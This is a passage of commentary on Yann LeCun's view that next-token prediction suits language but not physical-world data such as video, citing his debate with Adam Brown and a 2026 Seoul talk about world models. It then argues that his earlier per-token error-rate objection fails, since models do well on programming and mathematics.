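*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still considers language models a dead end. He left Meta to build an alternative, but his main argument has changed. In a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he accepted that predicting tokens works for language, because a vocabulary is finite. He argued that it fails for video and other data from the physical world, where nobody can list everything that might happen next and give each possibility a probability.

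LeCun repeated the point in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, he said, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict. His company is working on "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.

This objection doesn't depend on $(1-e)^n$, and neither long proofs nor longer task horizons refute it. It is also a narrower claim about language models than the one on his 2023 slide. Programming and mathematics require very long outputs, and a single wrong step can ruin the result, so if models do well there, they can't be limited by a constant and permanent error rate per token.
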